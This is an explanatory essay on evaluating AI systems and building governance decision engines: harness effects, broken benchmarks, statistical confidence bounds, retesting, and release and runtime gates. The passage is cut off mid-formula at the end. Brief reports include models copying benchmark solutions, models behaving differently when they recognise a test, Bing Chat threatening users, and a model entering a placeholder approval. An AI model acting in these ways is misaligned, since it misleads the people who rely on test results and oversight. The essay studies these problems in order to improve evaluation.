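Scores can also change when the scoring rule stays fixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's flagship model from the same day in September 2026. Any threshold between those scores would produce opposite verdicts on the same model.

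The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

OpenAI had noticed the effect two months earlier, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, and also its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep figuring out each game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

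Reasoning effort also affects scores, though mainly in one harness. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its effort setting, and it did worse on "low" effort than with no reasoning (35.2%). Under the adapter, it scored above 96% at every setting.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own launch story, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the proper comparison was with 62.7%. An engine that compares each new version with the last would make the same mistake whenever its records omitted the harness.

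ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, because it regards them as answers to different questions. Whoever writes a decision rule has to choose one. The Standard harness suits a company that is comparing suppliers, because it treats every model the same way. A company testing its own product should use the software the product will run on. For a rule about dangerous capabilities, the best choice is probably the strongest set-up that users could plausibly assemble, since some of them will assemble it. The choice has to be made before the test, because anyone who chooses after seeing both scores is in effect choosing the outcome. A developer wants the high score in an advertisement and the low one under a capability limit.

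### Faults in the tests themselves

A complete and honest record can still describe a bad test. SWE-Bench Pro sets programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects and checks the solutions with hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the replacement for an older, contaminated benchmark. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, adopted it for a public dashboard, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* listed "ground AI safety discussions" as one purpose. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

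The audit began with an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks. Another review, in which five software engineers checked each task, found 249. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

The faults raise some scores and lower others. Some hidden tests require details that the task never mentioned, so they reject correct solutions. Others check so little that unfinished solutions pass. Some task descriptions omit a requirement that the tests enforce, or steer the model towards the wrong behavior. The engineers identified insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review identified it as the main fault in 4.1%.

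These errors don't simply cancel out. Leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. Lax tests probably explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

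OpenAI says that such results inform its deployment and safety decisions. A decision engine that enforces a limit on models' coding ability would have kept using SWE-Bench Pro until somebody intervened. If the engine links every verdict to the version of the test behind it, the company can at least find the verdicts it needs to reopen.

Safety benchmarks have another weakness when the model is small: they can give partial credit for irrelevant or incoherent answers. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five widely used safety and bias benchmarks on 26 models with at most 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware. For four of the five benchmarks, an automated judge scored each answer 1 if it was safe, 0 if it was harmful and 0.5 if it was ambiguous. Small models often produce irrelevant or incoherent answers, which score 0.5 because they are neither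 harmful nor refusals.

GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, for example, clearly refused 24% of the dangerous requests on AirBench, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. It answered 7% harmfully, and the judge was undecided on the other 69%. Llama 3.2-3B, which is five years newer and about 25 times larger, refused 50% and answered 43% harmfully, with the judge undecided on 7%.

| Value of an ambiguous answer | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2-3B |
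|---|---|---|
| 0 (harmful) | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (the usual value) | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 1 (safe) | 0.93 | 0.57 |

If a rule required a safety score of 0.55, GPT-2 Small would pass and Llama would fail under the usual scoring. GPT-2 Small does give fewer harmful answers, but probably because it can barely follow the request, so its score partly measures incompetence. A company that later replaced it with a more fluent model from the same family couldn't assume the safety score would still apply.

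Test results also depend on which model judges the answers. Two judge models gave the same grade to 75% of the answers on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful behavior, and most of their disagreements were over whether an answer was ambiguous. On a simpler set of 100 obviously unsafe prompts, they agreed on 81% but contradicted each other outright on 11%, compared with 4% on HarmBench. The scoring rule in a record should therefore name the judge and its version.

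Shaik and colleagues recommend reporting the share of ambiguous answers, $AR$, alongside an adjusted score:

$$S_{\text{adj}} = S_{\text{raw}}(1 - AR)$$

The adjustment lowers GPT-2 Small's score to 0.18 and Llama's to 0.49. The study presents it as a diagnostic aid and doesn't claim that it measures safety. Nobody graded the answers by hand, so the study can't establish which judge was right, but the ranking depends on an arbitrary half point either way. The problem is much milder for larger models, which left far fewer answers ambiguous on AirBench.

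### Whether the test measures what the rule is about

A test result is valid if it supports the conclusion drawn from it. GPT-2 Small's average of 0.59 is accurate but is weak evidence of safety. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) separates the problem into three parts and illustrates it with a hiring system that predicts how long an applicant would stay in a job.

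Construct validity concerns whether a measurement means what its user thinks it means. An employer might wrongly take a forecast that an applicant will leave early as a sign that the applicant lacks diligence, when people also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers. Internal validity concerns whether the data support the claimed relationship in the setting studied. A prestigious degree may correlate with good performance ratings only because both follow from earlier advantages. External validity concerns whether the finding holds for other people, places and times. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,298 participants in which people who used a language model identified medical conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources, even though the same models had done well when tested alone.

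More data of the same kind won't always help. Let $o$ stand for everything a test can observe and $z$ for the hidden property of interest. Someone who proposes an account $q(z \mid o)$ of how the two are related gets the joint distribution

$$p_q(o, z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o)$$

and every such account predicts exactly the same observations, $p(o)$. The results can't decide between the accounts without a further assumption or a new kind of evidence. A chatbot that resists 94% of a familiar set of attacks may be robust, or its developers may have trained it on attacks just like these. Another thousand attacks of the same type would fit both explanations, whereas a new type might separate them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them.

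Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions write a "Validity Case" for each claim that justifies an important decision. The case states the claim, the evidence for it and the limits within which the evidence holds, such as the tasks, languages, tools and model versions that the tests covered. It also sets out what the institution must do if the evidence no longer supports the claim. The institution may have to narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions.

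An engine could compare the stated limits with the actual deployment and, for example, refuse to let a chatbot tested only in English answer customers in Polish. A competent reader would still have to judge whether the document's argument is sound. The institution that wants to rely on the claim also bears the burden of proof, which is fair to the people affected but gives the institution a reason to overstate its case. Mukundan and colleagues therefore call for independent review.

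They also warn against averaging everything into one risk score, because strong evidence on one point can then hide a serious weakness on another. Averaging test scores has the same problem. The marketing system's safety filter scored 99.2% on overtly harmful texts and 66% on misleading ones, an average of 82.6%, so it would pass a rule requiring 80% overall. Setting a separate limit for each test, and blocking the system if it misses any of them, avoids this.

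### When evidence expires

Because a system can change after a sound test, Paul and Nandy tie the life of a test result to events. Governance-as-Code monitors five signals:

- a shift in the system's answers over a rolling 24 hours, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one statistical distribution departs from another
- a change in the document collection
- an edited prompt template
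- a change to an adapter, a small trained add-on that adjusts the model
- a new ability, which the software looks for once a month

The response depends on how serious the signal is. At the first tier, the software automatically repeats the robustness tests within four hours. The second tier adds a manual review of the system's risks within 48 hours. The third tier, which includes newly discovered abilities, requires a full reassessment against the law. The advisory chatbot gained such an ability after its owner adapted the model. It could reason through regulations in several steps, but the original model's documentation didn't list this ability, and none of the 14 risks in the owner's register covered it.

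Paul and Nandy don't say whether the chatbot should go on answering while the checks run. At 12,000 queries a day, it would give about 2,000 answers before a four-hour deadline and 24,000 before a 48-hour one. If a new index triggered the checks, a cautious company could return to the old one in the meantime, but it can't as easily undo a change in its customers' questions. With monthly probing, a new ability may also go unnoticed for weeks.

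Evidence can also expire when the system hasn't changed, because attackers invent new methods or a benchmark turns out to be faulty, as SWE-Bench Pro did. Retest triggers tied to events in the system miss both cases. A maximum age, such as the seven days in the chatbot's robustness rule, forces regular retests, but repeating an outdated set of attacks doesn't show whether the system can resist new ones, so somebody has to review the tests as well as the system.

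### Acting before the evidence is in

Some risks are much easier to measure than others. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments that wait for strong evidence before regulating will systematically neglect risks that are hard to study. For instance, developers can readily find openly prejudiced statements in a model's output and train them away, while subtler associations survive. Past records also contain no examples of unprecedented disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

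Companies also control much of the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. And an industry facing regulation gains from delay. Casper and colleagues compare two similar passages. In the first, a doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that action on tobacco should wait for "reasonably positive evidence". The second is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill.

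The opposing camp thinks costly, binding rules need strong justification. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers make major commitments. The investor Martin Casado would keep existing rules until it is clear what AI adds to the dangers of ordinary computer systems. The worry is reasonable, since a rule aimed at a misunderstood risk can impose costs without preventing the harm.

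In a later interview, published as Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani described a paper in *Science* by 20 scholars who, like him, want policy to speed up the production of evidence. They propose incentives for companies to let outsiders test models before release, with published results that include how much time and access the testers had. They also want legal protection for people who test models in good faith. Bommasani conceded that opponents of regulation have stalled it in the past by demanding evidence.

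The two sides agree on this much. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation that would help governments find and study risks, and they consider it self-defeating to postpone transparency rules for lack of evidence. They also complain, fairly, that five of the 2024 essay's authors hadn't disclosed their industry ties, but this doesn't refute the essay. Similarly, the tobacco comparison shows that an industry can ask for evidence in bad faith, but not how much evidence an expensive restriction should require.

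Whoever writes a decision rule has to choose whether a system can be released when no good test exists for a risk. Allowing release unless a test finds danger does nothing about risks that nobody can measure yet. Blocking release until a test shows safety pushes the developer to produce the evidence, but it also holds up harmless systems for which no good test exists.

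## From uncertain results to a verdict

Even a sound test covers only a sample of what a system will do. Suppose the owner of the credit chatbot adds a rule that allows release only if fewer than 1% of conversations contain a dangerous failure, such as urging a customer to take a loan they plainly can't repay. Testers run 500 independent trials and find two dangerous failures, a rate of 0.4%. An engine that simply compares 0.4% with 1% releases the chatbot.

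Two failures in 500 trials could be a false pass. A chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would fail five times in 500 trials on average, but in about 12% of tests it would fail only twice or less by chance.

### Two failures in 500 trials

A more careful rule compares the limit with an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest true rate that could still plausibly have produced so good a result. If a test of $n$ trials finds $x$ failures, the one-sided 95% bound is the rate $p_u$ at which $x$ or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

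$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,p_u^{\,k}\,(1-p_u)^{n-k}=0.05$$

For two failures in 500 trials, the upper bound $p_u$ is about 1.25%, so the chatbot fails. It would pass if the engine used the observed rate of 0.4%, so a rule that requires a rate "below 1%" is incomplete unless it specifies which figure to use.

If the test finds no failures, only the first term of the sum remains, and the condition becomes $(1-p_u)^n = 0.05$. Setting $p_u$ to 1% gives $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$, so the chatbot needs 299 clean trials. With one failure it needs 473 trials, and with two it needs 628. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies the same mathematics to testing a safeguard with planted faults. If the safeguard catches all 299 planted faults, we can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of faults like them.

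This protection against false passes causes many false blocks when the test is small. The table shows a chatbot's chance of passing at different true failure rates.

| Trials | Failures allowed | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 500 | 1 | 4% | 29% | 91% |
| 1,941 | 12 | 5% | 82% | nearly 100% |

A chatbot whose failure rate is half the permitted maximum still fails the 299-trial test more than three times out of four. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore limits both the chance of passing a system that breaks the rule and the chance of failing one that meets it when it calculates how many tests to run. A company that budgets for only the minimum 299 trials will probably fail unless its product is far better than the rule requires.

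Lower limits require many more trials. After $n$ trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one failure in a billion would require about three billion.

Ordinary benchmarks therefore cannot reliably measure rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A clean result on AdvBench is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but it barely distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because a model with the higher rate would pass 77% as often as one with the lower. Kaur proposes using a test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. If an attack team would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed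 attack by that team would cut the odds that a model is dangerous ninefold. Equally strong evidence for a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful response. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and evaluators would have to measure a team's actual rates on models already known to be dangerous or acceptable before using them.

All of these calculations assume independent trials that resemble real use. If testers ask 50 questions ten times each and the chatbot gives the same answer every time a question is repeated, they have 500 results but only 50 trials' worth of evidence. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8% instead of 0.6%.

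*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) tested a gate of this kind that reads instructions for connecting sensors to a machine. The gate releases a plan only if the instructions settle which sensor to use and which direction counts as positive. İşcan set a limit of 5% on false releases before the benchmark existed. The gate made 83 releases without an error, which put an upper bound of 3.54% on its false-release rate. It later made one false release among 146 on other tasks. The two results are compatible, because the first allowed for a rate as high as 3.54%, or about five false releases in 146.

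Two failures in 500 trials don't show that the credit chatbot is dangerous either, since the true rate could also be below 0.1%. An engine limited to "release" and "block" has to choose one despite this uncertainty. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed method for companies, can call for more samples instead. It sets a minimum level and a higher target, and judges the system by the unfavorable end of its confidence interval. If the interval spans both levels, more samples are needed. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) separates doubtful results from missing ones. When evidence is missing, its engine can return "not evaluable" or ask for a manual review, but it can never return a pass.

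### Testing again

Extending a test after every disappointing result gives the chatbot extra chances to pass. With a bound of 1.25%, another 128 trials without a failure would bring the total to two failures in 628, and the chatbot would pass. But suppose the owner checks after 299 trials, allowing no failures, then after 473, allowing one, then after 628, allowing two, and stops at the first pass. Any one of these checks alone would pass a chatbot whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit 5% of the time, but the three together would pass it 9.3% of the time.

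*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound drops below the limit. The method bounds the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, rather than the overall failure rate, because developers can usually fix or plan for failures they have seen.

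Good's classic 1953 estimate of that chance divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. The estimate is 2/500, or 0.4%, if the chatbot's two failures were of different kinds, and zero if they were of the same kind, although an upper bound would be higher. On records of real coding agents, Li and colleagues' bound was tighter than bounds built directly on Good's estimate. Someone still has to decide which failures are of the same kind, and a developer who defines the kinds broadly will finish testing sooner.

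Sometimes collecting more of the same data can't settle a decision. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose owner wants to add a stricter gate. The gate refuses risky actions and lets the agent try something else. The existing logs contain no refusals, so they can't show what the agent would do after one. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide on either of two such gates. The team then restarted the agent from saved states, only in the runs where the new gate would have refused an action. This gave the same verdicts as a live test and needed half as many calls to the agent.

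For a gate that simply stops the agent, the log may also lack a field recording whether the harm came before or after the point where the gate would have acted. This gap raised the highest harm rate still compatible with the evidence by a factor of up to 2.5. The method is useful for a decision engine because it ends in either a verdict or a statement of the evidence still missing.

The danger of repeated testing is greatest when every attempt starts afresh. A chatbot exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each 299-trial test. Over five independent attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is

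$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.226$$

or 22.6%. A determined owner could get a borderline chatbot released just by resubmitting it.

A decision rule therefore has to state what happens after a failed test. If the chatbot hasn't changed, a second test is more evidence about the same system, so the engine should add the trials together. Three failures in the first 299 trials and none in the next 299 make three in 598. The bound is then about 1.3%, so the chatbot still fails despite its perfect second test. If the developers have changed the chatbot, the old trials describe a different version, so the new one needs a fresh test at a stricter level than the first. The engine also needs a log of every attempt, including those the owner abandoned halfway. Otherwise, an owner could avoid both requirements by reporting only the last attempt.

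How strict a later test should be depends on how many attempts the rule permits. With a maximum of five, each could have an error allowance of 1%, which takes 459 clean trials and keeps the total risk just under 5%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, set no maximum. Their allowance shrinks with the square of the attempt number, so the total stays within budget however many versions the developers submit. Applied to a total of 5% and the chatbot's 1% limit, their schedule gives these requirements:

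| Attempt | Error allowance | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 348 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 486 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 567 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 668 |

Sun and colleagues tried the schedule on AI agents that analyze experiments, aiming to keep the rate at which the agents claimed nonexistent effects to at most 5%. In each run, a language model proposed ten successive updates to the agent. Without any check, the error rate reached 9.8% in drug studies and 18.3% in product experiments. With the schedule, it never exceeded 4.5%, and the agents' ability to detect real effects was 82% and 96%, respectively, of what the best valid updates would have given them. A simulator supplied unlimited new data for those tests, but the chatbot's owner would have to write or collect hundreds of new conversations for each attempt.

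Reusing the old conversations would take less work, but it would undermine the guarantee. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent reproduces the right answer on every stored test and claims an effect for any other data. It gets a perfect score on the benchmark but is always wrong on new data in which no effect exists.

Moving the threshold after the test has a similar effect. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) points out that a threshold chosen to meet a 5% error target on some data will meet it on that data by construction. The threshold has to be chosen on one part of the data and checked on another.

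### What each error costs

The 95% confidence level is a convention. It limits how often a chatbot at the limit will pass, without regard to how bad that would be compared with a false block. A rule can state this comparison openly. Let $p$ be the probability, given the evidence, that release would cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Let $C_{\text{pass}}$ be the cost of a false pass and $C_{\text{block}}$ the cost of a false block. Releasing the system has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{pass}}$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}$. Blocking is cheaper when $p\,C_{\text{pass}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}$, that is, when

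$$p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{pass}}}$$

If a false pass is 20 times as bad as a false block, the engine should block when the probability that a pass would be wrong exceeds $1/21$, or 4.8%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is $1/100$, or 1%. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) credits this method of setting thresholds to a 2001 paper by Elkan. The method works for any choice between two actions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether a donor kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence. In the paper's main setting, wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence is twice as bad as wrongly removing it, so a kidney stays only if the model gives at least a two-thirds probability that it belongs there.

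The 1% threshold is the risk of a wrong release that the owner will accept, whereas the 1% limit in the chatbot's rule is how often the chatbot may fail. The upper bound doesn't give $p$ either, because a 95% bound below the limit doesn't mean that there is a 5% probability that the chatbot exceeds the limit.

Calculating $p$ from a test result requires a starting belief. Kaur's analysis uses a simple method, multiplying the prior odds of danger by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the chatbot is either dangerous, with a failure rate of 1%, or acceptable, with a rate of 0.5%. Two failures in 500 trials are about a third as likely if the chatbot is dangerous as if it is acceptable, so the result cuts the odds of danger to roughly a third of their prior value.

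| Probability of danger before the test | After the test | Verdict at 1 to 20 | Verdict at 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24.6% | block | block |
| 10% | 3.5% | release | block |
| 2% | 0.7% | release | release |

The test is the same in every row, but the verdict also depends on an initial belief and a cost ratio, which someone has to choose. A developer who is sure of the product will start at 2%, and a sceptical regulator perhaps at 50%. The confidence bound avoids this dispute, which is an advantage when several parties must accept the rule, but it does so by leaving out the costs.

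The company loses sales from a false block, while a false pass mostly hurts its customers. If the company counts only its own losses, it might set the ratio at 1 to 3 and the threshold at 25%, and it would release the chatbot even in the first row. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows how the best setting depends on the ratio. As a robot's error went from half as bad as deferring to 20 times as bad, the best setting moved from acting on every prediction to deferring often. The method finds the best setting for a given ratio, but the user has to choose the ratio.

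When an engine can send doubtful cases to a person, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) proves that expected cost is lowest if the engine acts automatically only when its confidence exceeds $1 - C_r/C_e$, where $C_r$ is the cost of escalation and $C_e$ the cost of a wrong automatic action. If a review costs 5 and an error costs 100, the engine should act only above 95%. The proof requires calibrated confidence. If answers given with 95% confidence are right only 65% of the time, each automatic action costs 35 on average, seven times as much as a review.

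### Confidence in the decision

The rule in *The AI Evaluability Gap* builds on the same idea. It permits a decision only if the confidence in that decision, $\mathrm{Conf}$, exceeds a required level $\tau$. The paper treats $\mathrm{Conf}$ as a judgement that the evidence meets a standard, and compares it to the legal phrase "guilty beyond reasonable doubt". The organization must set $\tau$ beforehand, and $\tau$ rises with the stakes and with the imbalance between the two errors.

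The paper illustrates what this adds to the statistics with two hospitals that both report 94% accuracy from the same diagnostic model. Hospital A introduced the model in a randomized order, so it can compare results with and without it. It also records every case in which a doctor overrules the model, watches for drift, and keeps records that an outsider can check. In Hospital B, doctors use the model when they find it helpful, and the only evidence is the 94% figure, so only Hospital A can defend its decision to deploy.

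If both hospitals counted the same number of cases, they would have the same upper bound on their error rates. But the doctors at either hospital may have been right more than 94% of the time before the model arrived, and only Hospital A can find out. Hospital B's figure might also come mainly from easy cases, since its doctors choose when to use the model.

The paper doesn't specify the rule precisely enough to program. It allows several incompatible ways to calculate $\mathrm{Conf}$, including Bayesian probabilities and structured expert judgement, and gives no values for $\tau$. It doesn't explain how to combine evidence about safety, fairness and business value, which it calls its most important open theoretical question. It also doesn't say how to deal with people who manipulate the evidence, and nobody has tested whether organizations that follow the rule make better decisions.

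The cost formula could fill part of the gap. If $\mathrm{Conf}$ is the probability that release is safe, a cost ratio of 1 to 20 implies a $\tau$ of 95.2%, and a ratio of 1 to 99 implies 99%. But the paper permits other readings, so two organizations could apply the same rule to the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts. For now, the rule is better suited to discussion by a release committee than to automated enforcement.

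Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy that sets how much weight an AI's recommendation gets against an established procedure and adjusts that weight as evidence of the AI's reliability accumulates. The policy relies little on the AI's self-reported confidence. In mainly synthetic tests, it beat a fixed confidence threshold and other simple rules when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When quality was persistently poor, a simpler rule that fell back on the established procedure did better. Dixon scored all the policies on the objective his own was designed to maximize, so its lead is unsurprising.

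### Rules or a language model as the judge

An engine may apply a rule with ordinary software or ask a language model to judge the case. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, compared the two on DGF-Bench, a benchmark of 300 synthetic company projects. Each project is a request to buy software, connect systems or build an application, and it passes through five or six review gates such as security, legal and architecture. At each gate the reviewer chooses among five verdicts, from approval to refusal, and refusing a bad project counts as a success. The reviewer must also list every defect and required action, quote the evidence exactly, and stay within its authority.

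Three language models reviewed the projects, producing 899 evaluable runs; one other run failed for technical reasons. A deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, also reviewed the projects.

| Reviewer | Correct verdicts | Gates passed in full | Complete routes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules program | 100% | 100% (1,700 of 1,700) | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 94.98% | 76.92% |
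| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.1% | 83.29% | 42.33% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 95.2% | 74.18% | 24.67% |

The routes score much lower because one failed gate fails the whole route. A reviewer that passes each gate with probability $g$, independently of the others, completes a route of $k$ gates with probability $g^k$. For Gemini this gives $0.9498^6 \approx 73\%$ on the longer routes and 77% on the shorter ones, or about 75% overall, slightly below the observed 76.92%. Luna's and DeepSeek's results are each about six points higher than this calculation predicts, so their failures tended to cluster in the same projects. Canale warns against multiplying gate scores for this reason, and the route score has to be measured directly.

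Errors also compound in engines without language models. If six gates each wrongly block 5% of good projects, and their errors are independent, 26% of good projects will be wrongly blocked at least once. Extra gates don't give equal protection against false passes, because a missing contract may be detectable only at the legal gate.

Gemini's failures were milder than its route score suggests. It reached the right verdict at every gate, and its 85 failed gates all broke the evidence requirements. In one example, from a project called Meridian, it correctly found that a required component was missing but quoted two fields from the record in reverse order, so the gate counted as failed. When Canale accepted certain harmless differences of this kind, Gemini's score rose to 99.06% of gates and 94.98% of routes.

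The other two models made more serious mistakes. Luna approved a contract review although the data processing agreement was missing. DeepSeek, forced to submit a final answer, entered a placeholder approval for a project it should have refused. That false approval came as much from the surrounding software as from the model, since an engine could instead block a project whose review is unfinished.

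The models were also inconsistent. Canale ran 15 of the projects three more times with each model. Gemini completed all three runs on nine of them, Luna on three, and DeepSeek on none. If an unchanged project can receive a different verdict, a company has a reason to resubmit it, and the chance of a favorable verdict rises with each attempt, as it did for the chatbot.

The rules program's perfect score depended on careful preparation. The program received each project's facts in structured form and the company's policies as executable rules, and those same rules defined the correct answers. The models had access to the same facts and rules, so the comparison is fair for the narrow task of applying clear rules to clean data, and the program is plainly the better choice for that task. But the program never had to read contracts or a vaguely worded policy, so the result doesn't show whether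 it or the models would do better with those.

No reviewer can make up for a fact that is missing from the material they are given. Canale built two versions of a project with identical text in all 26 Word documents. The only difference was the status of a supplier check, stored in a separate data file, which changed the correct verdict from approval to rework. Neither a person nor a model could have determined the correct verdict from the documents alone.

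Canale proposes having agents collect the facts and ordinary software apply the rules, but has not tested the combination. İşcan's sensor gate is similar to this design. A small language model proposed the plans. On 22 tasks where the instructions didn't allow an answer, the model invented one 21 times, and the fixed gate rejected all 21.

The gate was much weaker against false information from outside. The system could ask the user when the instructions left something open, and İşcan tested what happened if the user answered wrongly. The gate released a wrong plan in 169 of 431 such cases, because it could check whether the plan followed from the text but not whether the user's answer was true.

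## Carrying out the decision

If the verdict is to block the credit chatbot's new index, a release gate can keep the index out of use. Once a system is in use, a runtime engine can stop its individual actions.

### At the release gate

Most software companies release new versions through a pipeline, a series of automatic steps that build, test and install the product. Each step returns a number called an exit code when it finishes. Zero means success, and any other number stops the pipeline.

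Confident AI's *Introduction to AI Governance*, the documentation of a commercial product, describes how one such gate works. A company defines "controls", each a single measurable requirement such as a pass in the latest official attack test, and groups them into a policy. When the pipeline reaches the gate, the software assesses every control and assigns one of four statuses.

| Status | Meaning | Effect on the release |
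|---|---|---|
| PASS | the system meets the requirement | may continue |
| FAIL | the system doesn't meet the requirement | stops |
| ERROR | the check couldn't run, usually because someone set it up wrongly | stops |
| NO_DATA | there was nothing to assess, for example no test run yet | stops |

The chatbot's new index would not be released if it gave too many wrong answers, if the test was misconfigured, or if nobody had run the test. A control that the company has rated "Low" in importance, however, does not stop the release, whatever its status. Rating the attack test "Low" therefore has much the same effect as setting a HashiCorp rule to advisory.

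The gate also works only if the pipeline includes it, so an engineer can bypass it by installing an index by hand. A control that checks only the latest official test would accept a lucky pass after four failures unless the company limits reruns. The software repeats its assessments daily, but an exit code can stop only a release, so a product that starts to fail after launch stays in use until something else withdraws it. The software is on sale, but its introductory documentation gives no error rates for the gate.

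*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a stricter gate, which checks a signed file that accompanies each release. The file contains digital fingerprints of the model, prompt, tools and routing; the measured risk and its limit in each area; any unresolved findings; and an expiry date. Independent safety and security approvers sign it. The model stays offline if a signature is invalid, a risk exceeds its limit, a serious finding remains open or the file has expired. A material change to a released model cancels the approval. The design doesn't list a document index among the fingerprinted items, so the chatbot's owner would have to add a fingerprint of the index to detect a rebuild.

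This gate is mostly a design. Eslamimehr checked its logic in a formal model with eight states and specified the signing and rollback services but did not deploy them. The paper's large experiment measured how ten language models responded to harmful and harmless requests and did not test the gate.

### One action through a runtime engine

A runtime engine sits between an agent and its tools. *VeriWeave Govern* and *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* describe such engines in enough detail to follow one action from start to finish. Suppose an agent tries to install a new version of the credit chatbot on the company's live servers.

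The engine first needs the request in a standard form. UPA's main fields are who is acting, what they want to do, what it affects and in which circumstances. VeriWeave's form also includes the purpose, the supporting evidence and the time. In UPA's prototype, a language model translates ordinary English, so "Read customer data in the sales database" becomes the action `db:read` on the resource `sales`. The paper reports one such translation, which was correct. The application supplies the user's identity separately, so users can't pass as administrators through clever wording. A translation error could undermine all the later steps, because an engine that receives "read" instead of "delete" will apply the wrong rules.

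The engine then collects every rule that matches the request, since a permission and a prohibition may both apply. UPA's prototype checks its rules one by one. Its median decision time was about 3 milliseconds with 1,000 rules and 17 milliseconds with 5,000. If no rule matches, UPA denies the action, while VeriWeave sends it to a person.

A rule may also require evidence. In VeriWeave's installation example, the agent submits an approved change ticket, test results and a rollback plan. A small statistical model scores each document on features such as the authority of its source, whether it is current and whether it has a valid signature. The engine accepts documents that score above a threshold, which was 0.76 in the experiments. Each required type needs its own accepted document, so several weak reports can't make up for a missing ticket.

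VeriWeave now combines the results. Let $Q$ be the set of matching rules and $d_q$ the verdict that rule $q$ prescribes, and let $G$ be 1 if the required evidence is complete and 0 otherwise. The final verdict is

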